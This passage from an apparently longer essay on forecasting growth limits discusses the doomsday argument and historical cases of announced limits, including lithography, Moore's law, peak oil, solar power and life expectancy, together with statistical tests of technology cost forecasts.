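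This is a serious problem, but self-sampling can lead to equally presumptuous conclusions. In a 2022 dissertation, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considered two theories that both place Earth at the centre of a finite universe, but one universe has a trillion times as many observers elsewhere. Someone who uses self-sampling would be almost certain that the smaller universe is the real one, because being at the centre would be much less likely in the larger one, whereas someone who uses self-indication would favour neither theory.

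Bostrom rejects self-indication but still considers the doomsday argument inconclusive, because it also depends on who is in the reference class. The mathematics of the cancellation is not in dispute, but the result depends on a choice between assumptions that each have implausible consequences, which is a weak basis for changing the odds a thousandfold.

### When other processes exist

The choice matters much less when there are other processes to compare. Suppose half of all new products end up with a million buyers and half with 100 million, and your receipt shows you are buyer number 600,000. If you treat yourself as a random buyer of this product and ignore other products, you should be 99% sure that it is one of the small ones. But every product has exactly one buyer with that number, so half of the buyers with that number have bought a small product, and the probability that yours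 is small is 50%.

The larger number of buyers offsets the smaller chance that any one of them has a low number, just as two effects cancelled in Caves's example of long and short processes. The cancellation does not need the self-indication assumption, because all the buyers are real. The doomsday argument works only if the reference class contains nobody outside the process in question. Bostrom calls this the no-outsider requirement, and this case breaks it.

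The requirement applies to humanity too. If we knew the universe contained both short-lived and long-lived civilisations, and in what proportion, our birth rank would no longer shift the odds. Olum finds it strange that our prospects could depend on aliens too far away ever to affect us. Bostrom replies that the aliens would change only what we should believe about the danger, not the danger itself.

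Most kinds of growth have many outsiders. The final sizes of many past products and epidemics are on record, so a forecaster can use them as a comparison class. The position of one member then adds only the information that the total is at least as large as that position.

### Who counts as an observer

Even without outsiders, someone has to decide who belongs in the observer reference class. Olum changes the coin toss so that heads still produces ten humans, but tails produces ten humans and 990 chimpanzees. You are a human in one of the first ten rooms. Self-sampling makes you 99% confident of heads if your reference class includes chimpanzees, but leaves you at 50% if it doesn't. The answer depends on whether you could count as a random draw from a group that includes chimpanzees, even though you know you aren't one.

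Leslie thought that the choice of group need not cause trouble. Someone who wanted to know how many two-armed humans there would be could count only those, and someone interested in a wider group could count everyone in it. In his chapter, Bostrom tests this with the example of people who have haemophilia. Suppose doctors may soon be able to remove the condition from the gene pool. A patient who counts only other patients then has a reason to expect them to succeed, because success would mean fewer later patients and so make the patient's place in the group less unusually early. It seems odd that having the disease should be evidence about the progress of medicine.

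Leslie also suggested that people with a narrow reference class could correct for it by adjusting their prior probabilities. Bostrom responds with the example of people who know that Crick and Watson discovered the structure of DNA. Suppose you are sure that this class will end exactly when humanity does, and you give a 25% chance to that happening before 2100. Updating that probability on your position among all humans gives a different result from updating it on your position among those who know about DNA, so no honest choice of prior can make both results correct.

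Dividing people's lives into separate observations changes the answer again. *Doomsday Argument with Strong Self-Sampling Assumption*, an online post, finds that the argument becomes much sharper if you are a random observation instead of a random observer. Bostrom uses these finer units to avoid the doomsday conclusion. He holds that your reference class may vary with what you know at the time and that the choice is partly subjective, so you may choose a class that does not lead to that conclusion.

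### Applying the argument to itself

In 1997, P. T. Landsberg and J. N. Dewynne applied Gott's version of the doomsday argument to the argument itself. If a thing's age shows how long it will last, the argument's age should show how long it will last before somebody refutes it. Counting from Carter's work in 1983, the argument was then 14 years old, so Gott's rule gives it a 2.7% chance of surviving another 500 years. The same rule gives a species 200,000 years old only a 0.25% chance of dying out in that time, so by this rule the argument will almost certainly be refuted long before humanity dies out.

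Landsberg and Dewynne saw a paradox in this, and Bradley Monton and Sherrilyn Roush later argued that Gott's argument inevitably refutes itself. Their conclusion is too strong, because arguments do not become false with age in the way that plays lose their audiences, and a valid proof will never be genuinely refuted, however new it is. Anyone who knows this has a reason not to apply the rule to arguments.

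The objection does count against using the rule on everything. Once the rule's defenders exempt arguments because of what they know about arguments, they also have to consider what they know about species. Leslie's version is less vulnerable to the objection because it starts from a prior based on ordinary evidence. The comparison also depends on whether we count years or births. Counting births, at 150 million a year, raises the chance of extinction within 500 years from 0.25% to 43%.

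### From the end of a total to the ceiling of a level

The doomsday argument is about the total number of humans ever born. This total can't fall, so it reaches its ceiling when births stop. The number of people alive at one time has a different ceiling. For someone with a birth rank of 100 billion, the scale-free calculation gives a 95% chance that no more than two trillion humans will ever live. That limit would allow a population of 12 billion, with 80-year lives, to continue for about 12,700 years, or one of 120 billion for about 1,270 years, so it doesn't distinguish between these population sizes.

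Even a firm limit on the number of births would not show that humanity will end. Bostrom points out that a much smaller population could last a very long time without exceeding the limit. Our descendants might also change so much that they fall outside our reference class, and the limit would then apply only to humans like us.

The argument applies directly to a ceiling when the growing quantity is a count of members, such as everyone who has ever bought a product or caught a disease. With a scale-free prior, the median forecast for the final count is then twice the current count, as it was for Ord's album buyers. But outsiders are usually easy to find for such counts, and the records of earlier products or epidemics would replace both the prior and the shift.

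Other quantities, such as the airspeed record, have no members that an observer could be a random sample of. Someone asking how much higher the record will go can still claim to have arrived at a random moment, but this gives a forecast only of the time left, not of the level the record will reach.

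## Case histories of announced limits

Curve fits and arguments from age need little knowledge of what is growing. Engineers, geologists and demographers often know a great deal about it, and for about a century they have used that knowledge to announce limits to growth. Their record includes some bad failures and a few impressive successes.

### Printing smaller circuits

Chip makers print circuits with light. They coat a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, with a light-sensitive chemical called a resist. A machine called an aligner then projects the circuit pattern onto the resist through a template called a mask. Narrower lines allow more components on each chip. In the late 1960s aligners printed lines 10 to 15 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) wide, and by 1994 they could print lines well under one micrometre wide.

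Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, drew on interviews with more than a hundred people to explain why experts kept wrongly announcing the end of this method, known as optical lithography. They first did so with confidence in 1977, when they expected machines using X-rays or electron beams, which have much shorter wavelengths than light, to replace it within about a decade.

Their calculation started from a standard formula in optics, the Rayleigh criterion:

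w = cλ/A

Here w is the width of the narrowest line, λ is the wavelength of the light and A is the numerical aperture, a measure of the size of the lens. The factor c covers everything else that affects sharpness, including the resist. Aligners of the late 1970s used light with a wavelength of 0.436 micrometres and had an A of 0.167 and a c of about 1, which gives lines 2.6 micrometres wide. Experts thought that 0.24 micrometres was about the shortest wavelength anyone could use and that A could hardly increase. Those values put the limit at 1.44 micrometres, less than one halving below the 2.6 micrometres already reached.

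They ruled out larger lenses mainly because of the depth of focus, the distance above and below the wafer within which the image stays sharp. The depth of focus is 0.5λ/A², so a larger lens reduces it faster than it narrows the lines. Chip makers wanted a depth of focus at least three times the line width:

0.5λ/A² ≥ 3cλ/A, so A ≤ 0.5/(3c)

When c is 1, the largest acceptable A is 0.167 at any wavelength. This part of the limit therefore came from the margin of error that customers wanted, which they could change.

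### How the limit moved

Every quantity in the formula later changed. The table gives the narrowest line for values that Henderson reports.

| Wavelength (micrometres) | Lens size A | Factor c | Narrowest line (micrometres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.436 | 0.167 | 1 | 2.6 |
| 0.24 | 0.167 | 1 | 1.44 (the announced limit) |
| 0.24 | 0.43 | 1 | 0.56 |
| 0.24 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.48 |
| 0.24 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.38 |
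| 0.24 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.24 |

The leading aligners of the 1970s focused light with mirrors, and engineers found it very difficult to raise A above 0.167 with that design. Aligners that used lenses instead appeared in 1978, and by 1980 it was clear that chip makers would adopt them widely. Experts regarded lens-making as a mature science with little left to discover. Nikon and Canon, two Japanese companies that entered the industry in the early 1980s, then made a series of advances that their Western rivals took years to match.

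Larger lenses would have helped little if chip makers had still needed a depth of focus three times the line width. As line widths approached the limit, chip makers worked harder to cope with a shallow focus, and eventually the best of them needed a depth of focus only about equal to the line width. Replacing the 3 in the inequality with a 1 raises the largest acceptable A from 0.167 to 0.5.

Experts had assumed a value of 1 for the factor c, although this single number summed up many poorly understood details of how a factory worked. Improvements outside the aligner, namely better resists and tighter control of production, lowered c to about 0.8 in factories and 0.5 in research settings.

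These gains made it harder for rival methods to take over. The designers of the first X-ray aligners aimed for lines 1 to 1.5 micrometres wide, but by 1994 an X-ray machine had to print lines close to 0.1 micrometres wide to replace an optical one. X-ray masks were also fragile and had to be the same size as the finished pattern, whereas optical masks were typically five times larger. IBM alone had invested more than a billion dollars in X-ray lithography.

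Henderson argues that the forecasts failed because years of small improvements to one design had led everybody to take assumptions about lenses, customers and factories for granted. Experts then mistook current performance for an absolute limit. She adds that if X-ray machines had arrived on schedule, the forecast would have looked like a correct deduction from optics. The industry would then probably never have developed the lenses that proved the forecast wrong.

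She concludes that it may be fundamentally misleading to think that a technology's internal structure determines its limits. Her evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that the experts put the wrong values into the Rayleigh criterion. The formula itself held throughout, and every improvement worked by changing one of the quantities in it.

### Lithography after 1994

By 1994 experts had moved the limit of optical lithography to about 0.2 micrometres and expected another technology to replace it within three or four years. Moore (1995), in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, saw no way for conventional optics to get below 0.18 micrometres. He admitted that he and others had said the same about one micrometre, but he thought the problem was now more basic, because almost every material absorbs light at the wavelengths that finer lines would need.

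Chip makers passed this limit too. IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*, published in 2015, reports that transistors shrank below 0.1 micrometres in the early 2000s. By 2015 chip makers were using light with a wavelength of 0.193 micrometres, putting water between the lens and the wafer, and printing the finest patterns in two steps. The planned successor, extreme ultraviolet light, was more than ten years late. It entered mass production around 2019, using a wavelength of 0.0135 micrometres and mirrors in a vacuum instead of lenses. Moore was right that absorption would eventually force a change of optics, but by then the lines were far narrower than he had thought possible.

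*Limits of Lithography* (2001), from Bell Labs, attributes the long survival of optical lithography largely to cost, since improving the existing machines had always been cheaper than replacing them. Moore had come to see cost itself as a limit. When he co-founded the chip maker Intel in 1968, a piece of production equipment cost about $12,000, and by 1995 he expected the price to reach $12 million within a couple of years.

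The price of lithography tools did keep rising, but according to IEEE Spectrum, a tool in 2015 that cost 100 times as much as one from 35 years earlier also patterned wafers 100 times as fast. Over the previous decade, the cost per square centimetre of finished silicon had risen by about 10% a year, while the area of a transistor had shrunk by about 25% a year. The cost per transistor therefore still fell by 17 or 18% a year. With transistors shrinking that fast, the cost per square centimetre would have had to rise by about a third each year to stop them getting cheaper.

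Moore had more success with an argument about the semiconductor industry's size. Its sales were about 0.1% of world economic output in 1986, and the trend implied 1% by 2005, 10% by 2025 and 100% by the middle of the century. He concluded that growth would have to slow relatively soon and said a share much above 1% would surprise him. The industry's share is still far below 10%.

### A slowdown that Moore predicted

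In 1975, Moore made his best forecast of a slowdown. The number of components on a chip had been doubling every year, and he divided that growth into contributions from larger chips, finer lines and what he called cleverness, which mostly meant leaving less unused space between components. He attributed about half of the progress to cleverness. But the newest memory chips already had their components packed side by side, with no unused space left to remove, so he expected the doubling time to lengthen from one year to about two. It lengthened to about two years for processors and 18 months for memory chips.

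Moore's date was less accurate. His calculation pointed to an earlier slowdown, but he expected the old pace to last another five years because he knew that Intel was preparing larger memory chips of the same kind. Those chips were especially sensitive to radiation from their own packaging, and Intel never sold them. Growth slowed at once.

Moore forecast slower growth, not a ceiling. The forecast worked because he had identified a source of growth that was certain to run out, the filling of unused space, and he could see how much space was left.

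### Different limits for the same component

In *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve* (1992), the business researcher Clayton Christensen found that disk-drive companies perceived different limits for the same component at the same time. Some switched to a new technology because they thought the old one was nearly exhausted, while others kept improving the old one.

Henderson reports Christensen's conclusion that a firm's forecast could be self-fulfilling. A firm that expects a component to stop improving moves its money and engineers to a competing technology. The old component then stops improving in that firm's products, and its curve flattens as predicted. Someone looking only at the curve could mistake the effect of the firm's spending choice for a physical limit. Comparing firms can reveal the difference, because a physical limit should stop all of them at about the same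 level.

### Processor clock speed

A processor's clock speed is the number of basic steps it performs each second. Clock speeds rose for decades as transistors shrank, because of a relationship named after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard. The power a transistor uses for switching is proportional to CV²f, where C is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), V is the voltage and f is the clock speed.

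If engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by 30%, about twice as many fit into the same area. Capacitance falls by 30%, and if they also cut the voltage by 30%, the clock speed can rise by about 43%. Each transistor then uses half as much power, so the chip produces no more heat per square centimetre than before. If the voltage stays the same, each transistor uses as much power as before, and the heat per square centimetre doubles.

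IEEE Spectrum describes how this ended in the early 2000s. Transistors had become so small that electrons leaked through them even when they were switched off, and engineers could no longer cut the voltage much without increasing the leakage. Clock speeds stopped rising rapidly around 2004, at just under 4 billion steps per second, and have less than doubled since.

The number of transistors on a chip kept rising, and designers used the extra ones to put several processors, called cores, on the same chip. Computing performance therefore kept improving, at least for tasks that several cores can share. A forecaster who correctly expected clock speed to level off would have been wrong to expect the same of computing in general.

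### The air-speed record

The air-speed record has not risen since 1976, when the SR-71, an American reconnaissance aircraft, reached about 3,500 km/h. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* suggests that a good engineer could have worked out the top speed of the last type of engine, and a good economist could have predicted that no country would pay to develop the next.

These are separate forecasts, and the engineer's alone would not have been enough. The historian Edward Constant, whom Henderson cites, found that engineers correctly predicted the limits of the piston engine from basic physics. Jet aircraft later flew much faster.

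The economic forecast explains why the record then stayed where it was. The X-15 rocket plane had already flown at more than 7,200 km/h in 1967, although its flight did not count for the same record because a bomber carried it into the air. Much faster flight was possible, but few customers needed it. Such a limit depends on what people want and can afford, so it could disappear if a government or company found a good enough reason to pay for a faster aircraft. It is also easier to explain afterwards than to predict, and the essay does not name anyone who predicted it at the time.

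### Peak oil

The best-known announcement of a limit on a natural resource came from M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell. In *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels*, Hubbert (1956) argued that because the amount of oil is finite, annual production must start at zero, rise to one or more peaks and eventually return to zero. The area under the annual production curve is the total amount ever produced, so Hubbert could sketch the rest of the curve from the record so far and an estimate of that total. If annual production has a single peak, it occurs at the inflection point of cumulative production.

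He estimated that the United States would produce a total of 150 billion barrels of oil, of which it had already produced about 52 billion. This put the peak at about 1965. Adding 50 billion barrels, as much as eight of the giant East Texas oil fields, delayed the peak only to about 1970. The delay was short because production was already so high that the country would use up the additional oil quickly, and much of that oil would be produced during the decline.

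US production peaked in 1970, at 9.6 million barrels a day according to Hart Energy (2018). The date matches Hubbert's higher estimate, while his lower one, which he considered more likely, put the peak five years too early. It was still a good forecast to make 14 years ahead.

Hubbert was less successful with the world. He estimated a total of 1,250 billion barrels and a peak around 2000, but Science News' *The Oracle of Oil* reports that production later exceeded his forecast, reaching more than 30 billion barrels in 2014. *M. King Hubbert, "Peak Oil," and U.S. Energy Policy* reports that he later raised the total to about 2,000 billion barrels and expected a peak of about 40 billion a year around 1995. Production was lower than that, and it did not peak then either. Sandberg and colleagues note that others have steadily predicted an imminent world peak ever since, even though they had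 good data and were right that oil is finite.

Then US production began to rise again. It reached 10.96 million barrels a day in 2018, above the 1970 record, according to *U.S. crude oil production grew 17% in 2018* (EIA, 2019). The EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency, attributes most of the growth over the previous decade to horizontal drilling and hydraulic fracturing, which let companies extract oil from dense rock. Production set a record of 13.7 million barrels a day in 2025, and the EIA forecasts 13.8 million for 2026 (*United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026*, 2026).

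Hubbert's totals covered only oil that producers could recover with 1956 methods, about a third of what was underground. He expected better methods to slow the decline after the peak without changing the peak's date much. He was right about the date, but he did not foresee that new methods would eventually raise production well above the old peak.

Hubbert's own paper contains a smaller example of such a recovery. In Illinois, geologists could at first find oil only from the few places where rock showed at the surface. Discoveries began around 1905 and mostly ended within about five years, and production declined for the next 25 years. In 1937 companies began to explore with seismographs, which detect underground structures. Production reached a second peak in 1940, considerably higher than the first, and he expected a third period of growth.

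### Successor curves

Growth can resume after a long flat or declining stretch, as oil production in Illinois did. The second rise is a successor curve, the S-curve of a new technique that takes over when an older one levels off.

Suppose an old technique has a ceiling of 100 and a new one has a ceiling of 1,000. Both grow logistically from 1 with the same early doubling time, but the new one starts only when the old one has reached 97. The best available performance then takes about eight and a half doubling times to rise from 90 to 100, and just over six more to reach 900. An observer who records only the best performance sees a long plateau, even though the new technique is growing exponentially for much of that time.

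Techniques that are still worse than the best one are therefore worth watching. But a promising new technique may never catch up, as investors in X-ray lithography discovered. Competition may also cause the old technique to start improving again. Henderson cites research by Utterback and Kim showing that home iceboxes improved dramatically once they had to compete with electric refrigerators. Gas lighting improved so much that it nearly bankrupted Edison's young electric company. In these cases, progress had probably been slow because of a lack of effort, not a physical limit.

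The length of a plateau is not enough to tell whether it is likely to be permanent. US oil production took 48 years to exceed its 1970 record, almost as long as the air-speed record has now stood. A forecaster has to find out what stopped the growth and whether anyone has both a way around it and a reason to use it.

### Forecasts of solar power

Forecasters can also predict a plateau too early. The International Energy Agency's annual *World Energy Outlook* includes forecasts of how much solar capacity the world will add. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* reproduces a chart comparing many years of these forecasts with actual additions. The agency repeatedly expected annual additions to level off near their latest value, but they continued to grow. This error is similar to that of the logistic fits that kept placing the inflection point at the date of the forecast.

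Øvrebø (2026), in *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft*, reports that the IEA now expects 547 gigawatts of new solar capacity in 2026, down from 634 in 2025, which would be the first fall in more than a decade. The main cause is China, which installed over 60% of the 2025 total. Its government changed the electricity market so that solar producers have to sell at market prices, far below what they received before. The research company BloombergNEF also thinks several large markets are reaching saturation, because operators have to switch plants off for more hours to avoid overloading the grid.

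Growth in annual solar additions slowed from 85% in 2023 to 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025, according to RenewEconomy's *The solar age is firmly established* (2026), which uses figures from the industry group SolarPower Europe. So Alexander's statement in May 2026 that solar additions grow at the same rate every year was already out of date.

Some forecasters had by then begun to overestimate growth. pv magazine's *BloombergNEF forecasts 584 GW of solar installations in 2026* (2026) reports that BloombergNEF cut its forecast for 2026 from 753 gigawatts in early 2025 to 649 that December and 584 in October 2026. By the end of November the forecast was 556.

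The fall in 2026 does not improve the IEA's earlier forecasts. A forecaster who predicts a plateau every year will eventually be right, but the earlier forecasts may have been far too low. It is unclear whether 2025 will remain the peak. The IEA expects 632 gigawatts of additions in 2030, about the same as in 2025, while SolarPower Europe expects 864.

Total capacity keeps growing even if annual additions stay flat. It passed 3,000 gigawatts in early 2026. A logistic curve with its inflection point in 2025 would level off at about 6,000 gigawatts. SolarPower Europe expects total capacity to reach 6,600 gigawatts by 2030, with the world still adding more every year.

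### Life expectancy

Life expectancy is the average age at death if current death rates continue. In 1928 Louis Dublin estimated the lowest death rate that each age group in the United States could reach. From these he calculated a maximum life expectancy of 64.75 years, compared with about 57 at the time. Oeppen and Vaupel (2002), in *Broken limits to life expectancy*, point out that non-Māori women in New Zealand, a country for which Dublin had no data, had already reached 65.93 in 1921.

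In 1990 Jay Olshansky and colleagues wrote that life expectancy at age 50 should not exceed 35 more years unless researchers made major breakthroughs in controlling ageing itself. Japanese women passed that limit in 1996.

Oeppen and Vaupel preferred to extend the trend. The highest female life expectancy in any country had risen in a nearly straight line since 1840, from about 45 years to almost 85, a gain of almost three months a year. If this continued, it would reach 100 in about six decades. The percentage growth rate had still fallen, since three months is a smaller share of 85 years than of 45.

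Since then, life expectancy has risen more slowly than the line. The line would have reached about 90 by the mid-2020s, but the life expectancy of Japanese women was only about 87. In 2024 Olshansky and other colleagues reported that gains had slowed since 1990 in the countries with the longest-lived populations. Their data ended in 2019, so the COVID-19 pandemic cannot explain the slowdown.

As with Moore's unused space, one source of growth in life expectancy was running out. Before 1950, most of the gain came from large reductions in death rates at younger ages. Those rates cannot fall below zero, and in rich countries they are now so low that further gains have to come mostly from keeping older people alive. This is a good reason to expect slower growth, but it does not show how far medicine could reduce death rates in old age, so we cannot calculate a ceiling from it.

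### The longest possible life

A limit on life expectancy would be different from a limit on how long any individual can live. Belzile, Davison and colleagues (2021), in *Is there a cap on longevity?*, reviewed the statistical evidence and reanalysed records of people who had lived past 105. They found that the risk of death seems to stop rising at about age 109. Most of their best estimates implied no upper limit on lifespan, and their 95% confidence intervals for the limit began at around 130 years. The oldest person in reliable records died at 122.

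They also explain how an analyst can find a limit that isn't there. The risk of death certainly rises until at least age 105. If most of the data come from people who died around 100, a standard model for extreme values extends that rise to later ages and necessarily produces a maximum age. Data on people over 110 do not support extending the rise that far.

The way researchers collect data can also create a false limit. One set of French records ends in 2017, so it can't include anyone born in 1910 who lived to 108, though it can include people born earlier who did. The greatest recorded age therefore falls for later years of birth. A similar cutoff could affect any study that measures how long things last while some are still going.

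Even if human lifespan has no fixed limit, people will not necessarily live much longer. If half of those who reached 110 survived each further year, only about one in a million of them would reach 130. The record would be very unlikely to rise that high, even though there would be no maximum age.

### What the better announcements had in common

Most of the failed limits combined a true constraint with a poor estimate of something people could change. The Rayleigh criterion is correct, the supply of oil is finite, and death rates cannot fall below zero. But lens makers found ways to increase A, drillers learned to extract oil from dense rock, and doctors reduced death rates below what Dublin had treated as the lowest possible.

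The forecasters often stated these conditions themselves. Dublin assumed present knowledge and no radical innovations, and Hubbert counted only the oil that existing methods could recover. Their calculations showed what was possible under those conditions but could not show how long the conditions would last, which people using the forecasts needed to know.

Several failed limits were also suspiciously close to the performance already achieved at the time. An expert who starts from the best current practice and allows for the improvements they can already imagine will usually arrive at a limit slightly above it. If the calculation leaves room for less than one doubling, the forecaster has good reason to check whether each value in it is a physical constant or merely the best anyone has achieved so far. For the values that people could change, the forecaster can ask who might change them and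 how much they would gain. In lithography the gains were enormous, because a small improvement in an aligner let the whole chip industry keep using its existing methods.

Forecasts of a slowdown did better when they identified a particular source of growth and showed that little of it was left. Moore could see that chips had no unused space left, and his argument about the world economry rested on the fact that no industry can be larger than the whole economy. The successful forecasts about piston engines also covered only one technique, not the speed of all aircraft.

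Someone can identify a real obstacle and still misjudge where the limit is. In 1995 Moore was right about the absorption of short wavelengths, but he badly underestimated how far engineers could get before absorption stopped them. A limit that follows from physical law alone, with no assumptions about current practice, deserves more confidence.

### Why famous failures are a biased sample

These cases cannot show how often experts who announce limits are wrong. People retell failed forecasts because the failures are surprising, and a correct forecast that some forgotten technology would stop improving makes a dull story. Alexander chose the solar forecasts, along with a forecast about AI, for what he calls a hall of fame of such mistakes.

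This kind of selection can make a mostly correct set of announced limits look mostly wrong. Suppose experts announce 100 limits, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong, and writers are ten times as likely to retell a wrong one as a right one. Then about 71% of the limits readers hear about will be wrong.

Oeppen and Vaupel report that the limits on life expectancy published between 1928 and 1990 were exceeded five years after publication on average, but they also mention that some of the more recent limits had not yet been exceeded. This average has a similar problem, because leaving out those limits makes it shorter than it would be for all of them. Our World in Data's *The rise of maximum life expectancy* presents an updated version of their graph as a record of limits repeatedly exceeded.

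Repeated forecasts about one technology can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. For decades, experts wrongly predicted the end of optical lithography, but those errors all concern the same technology and often had the same causes. They are much weaker evidence than the same number of errors about unrelated technologies.

There is also a bias in the other direction, because some wrong limits never get tested. If a firm stops improving a component because it believes little improvement is left, nobody may find out how much better the component could have become. US officials used Hubbert's forecasts to justify refusing subsidies for oil exploration, arguing that too little oil was left to find. Refusing subsidies can help cause the decline he forecast.

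Famous cases can show how forecasts of limits go wrong, but not how often. To estimate the failure rate, researchers would have to choose technologies without regard to how their growth ended, then count every limit that experts announced for them, including the ones that held.

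## Tests across many technologies

Several groups of researchers have applied the same test to many technologies rather than relying on famous cases. They used records of the performance of the best product on the market and the cost of producing one unit.

### Jumps and flat stretches

In 2005, the marketing researchers Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis tested the common belief that a technology's performance follows a single S-curve. In 14 technologies from four markets, they found long periods without improvement followed by sharp jumps.

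In *Demystifying Disruption*, Sood and Tellis (2010) extended the work to 36 technologies from seven markets. They counted technologies as separate only if they relied on different scientific principles, so incandescent bulbs and LEDs are two technologies, while large and compact fluorescent lamps are one. Most of the 36 did not follow an S-curve. Gas-discharge lighting, for example, stagnated for years and lost its lead to arc-discharge lamps, then regained it with a large improvement after almost 20 years. That improvement occurred within the same technology, because the scientific principle had not changed.

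In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, Sood, James and colleagues (2012) tested how well several models forecast the performance of 25 technologies. For each technology, they recorded the best performance of any product on sale each year, using the measure that mattered most to buyers, such as light per watt for lamps. They fitted each model to all but the last five years of data and then forecast those five years.

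A model of sudden steps separated by waits did best, with a median error of 0.20 on a logarithmic scale, or about 22%. A forecast of no change was next best, at 0.24. The logistic curve had an error of 0.27, the Gompertz curve 0.31 and an exponential 0.45. Adding information such as the number of competing technologies reduced the step model's error to 0.13.

This result is evidence against using smooth curves for short-term forecasts of performance, but the test covered only one five-year period, ending in 2009. Technologies could still have ceilings, since performance can approach a ceiling in jumps.

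### What a flat stretch shows

People often take a flat stretch as a sign that a technology is near its limit. The strength of this evidence depends on how long the technology usually goes between improvements. Sood and colleagues estimated that the average wait ranged from 1.25 years for magnetic storage to almost 20 years for incandescent bulbs.

Suppose you initially think a technology is equally likely to have reached its final limit or to keep improving at its usual pace, with improvements coming at random every w years on average. The chance of seeing no improvement for five years is e^(−5/w) if the technology can still improve and 1 if it has reached its limit. Bayes' rule then gives a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−5/w)) that a technology with no improvement for five years has reached its limit.

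| Technology | Average wait | Chance of five flat years if it can still improve | Probability that it has reached its limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic storage | 1.25 years | 2% | 98% |
| LED lighting | 3.6 years | 25% | 80% |
| Gas-discharge lighting | 14 years | 70% | 59% |
| Incandescent lighting | 19.7 years | 78% | 56% |

Five flat years would be strong evidence of a limit in magnetic storage but almost no evidence of one in incandescent lighting. Even 20 flat years in gas-discharge lighting would have a 24% chance of occurring if there were no limit.

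The calculation leaves out a third possibility, that improvement stopped because firms invested elsewhere. Including it would lower the probabilities in the last column, particularly for magnetic storage, where five flat years would need some explanation. A flat stretch is therefore better evidence that something has changed than that the technology has reached a physical limit.

### Forecasting costs from past dates

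Costs have a more regular record. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues collected cost and production figures for 62 technologies, in series covering 10 to 39 years. They cut off each series at each year in turn, forecast later costs from the earlier figures, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs.

The paper tested six formulas. One was a general version of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. Another was Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the number of units ever produced doubles. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

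The two laws perform similarly because production in almost every series grew roughly exponentially. Cumulative production then doubles at regular intervals, so a fixed fall in cost per doubling is also a fixed fall per year. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) likewise found only a slight advantage for Wright's law, and the two laws' errors were usually in the same direction.

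Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors of such forecasts should be. They treated the logarithm of cost, written c here, as a random walk with drift:

c(this year) = c(last year) + μ + shock

The drift μ is the average yearly change, which is negative when costs fall. Each year also adds a random shock of typical size s. The shock's effect is permanent because the next year starts from wherever the last one ended.

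To forecast h years ahead, the forecaster estimates the drift from the last m yearly changes and adds h times that estimate to the present value of c. There are two sources of error. If the future shocks are independent, they contribute hs² to the average squared error. The estimated drift also contains an error, with an average square of s²/m. The forecast multiplies that error by h, which multiplies its square by h². Together these give

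average squared error = s²(h + h²/m)

The table gives the typical error, the square root of this quantity, in units of one year's typical shock.

| Years ahead | Drift known exactly | Drift estimated from 16 changes | Drift estimated from 5 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 6.7 | 10.0 |

Farmer and Lafond checked this against 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, made up to 20 years ahead from only five yearly changes. The errors grew with time nearly as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice the predicted size, probably because a year of unusually slow or fast progress tends to be followed by another like it. Once they allowed for this, the predicted errors matched the real ones well. Forecasts also improved when they used more years of history, which suggests that the rates of improvement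 were fairly stable.

Farmer and Lafond's forecast for solar modules shows how useful this can be. Modules cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, and their price had been falling by about 10% a year. Continuing that trend gives about $0.30 in 2023, in 2013 dollars. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) gives a typical 2023 cost of $0.26, in 2020 dollars. Farmer and Lafond also estimated a 5% chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. Treating the yearly shocks as independent would have lowered that estimate to about 1%.

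### Why these tests do not locate the end of a trend

The tests show that cost trends often continue for a decade or more, at rates that differ greatly between technologies. They give much less information about where a trend ends. A random walk with drift has no floor, so its central forecast always continues the trend. Its error range includes the effects of past breaks in trend, but forecasters cannot use the model to predict when the next break will come.

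The results show a slight sign of slowing. At longer spans, costs fell somewhat less than Farmer and Lafond's method predicted. The difference was not statistically significant up to 11 years ahead, and beyond that they had fewer series to test. *Forecasting Trends in Time Series* also gives reason for caution. It found that, across 1,001 series of many kinds, forecasts that gradually flattened erratic trends were more accurate than those that extended them in a straight line, especially far ahead.

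The choice between Moore's law and Wright's law matters most when production stops growing exponentially. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that, at current growth rates, solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036, so their growth must slow before then. Under Moore's law, costs would keep falling by a fixed percentage each year, and solar electricity would cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050. Under Wright's law, with slower growth in production, it would cost $12 to $15. Nagy and colleagues had too few examples of slowing production to test which law predicts costs better when growth slows.

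Splitting a cost into parts can reveal a possible lower limit that can't be seen in the total. Baumgärtner and Farmer found that the cost of wind turbines has fallen by about 4% a year, while the other costs of building a wind farm, including installation and permits, have not fallen in almost three decades. If both patterns continue, the cost of wind power will fall to about $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and eventually level off at about $35. Solar has no such limit in their forecast, because both parts of its construction cost have been falling by about 12% a year.

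This is more informative than extending the total, but the floor holds only if the flat part stays flat. The lighting records show that a long flat stretch can end. A forecaster would want to know why installation and permits have not become cheaper before treating $35 as a limit.

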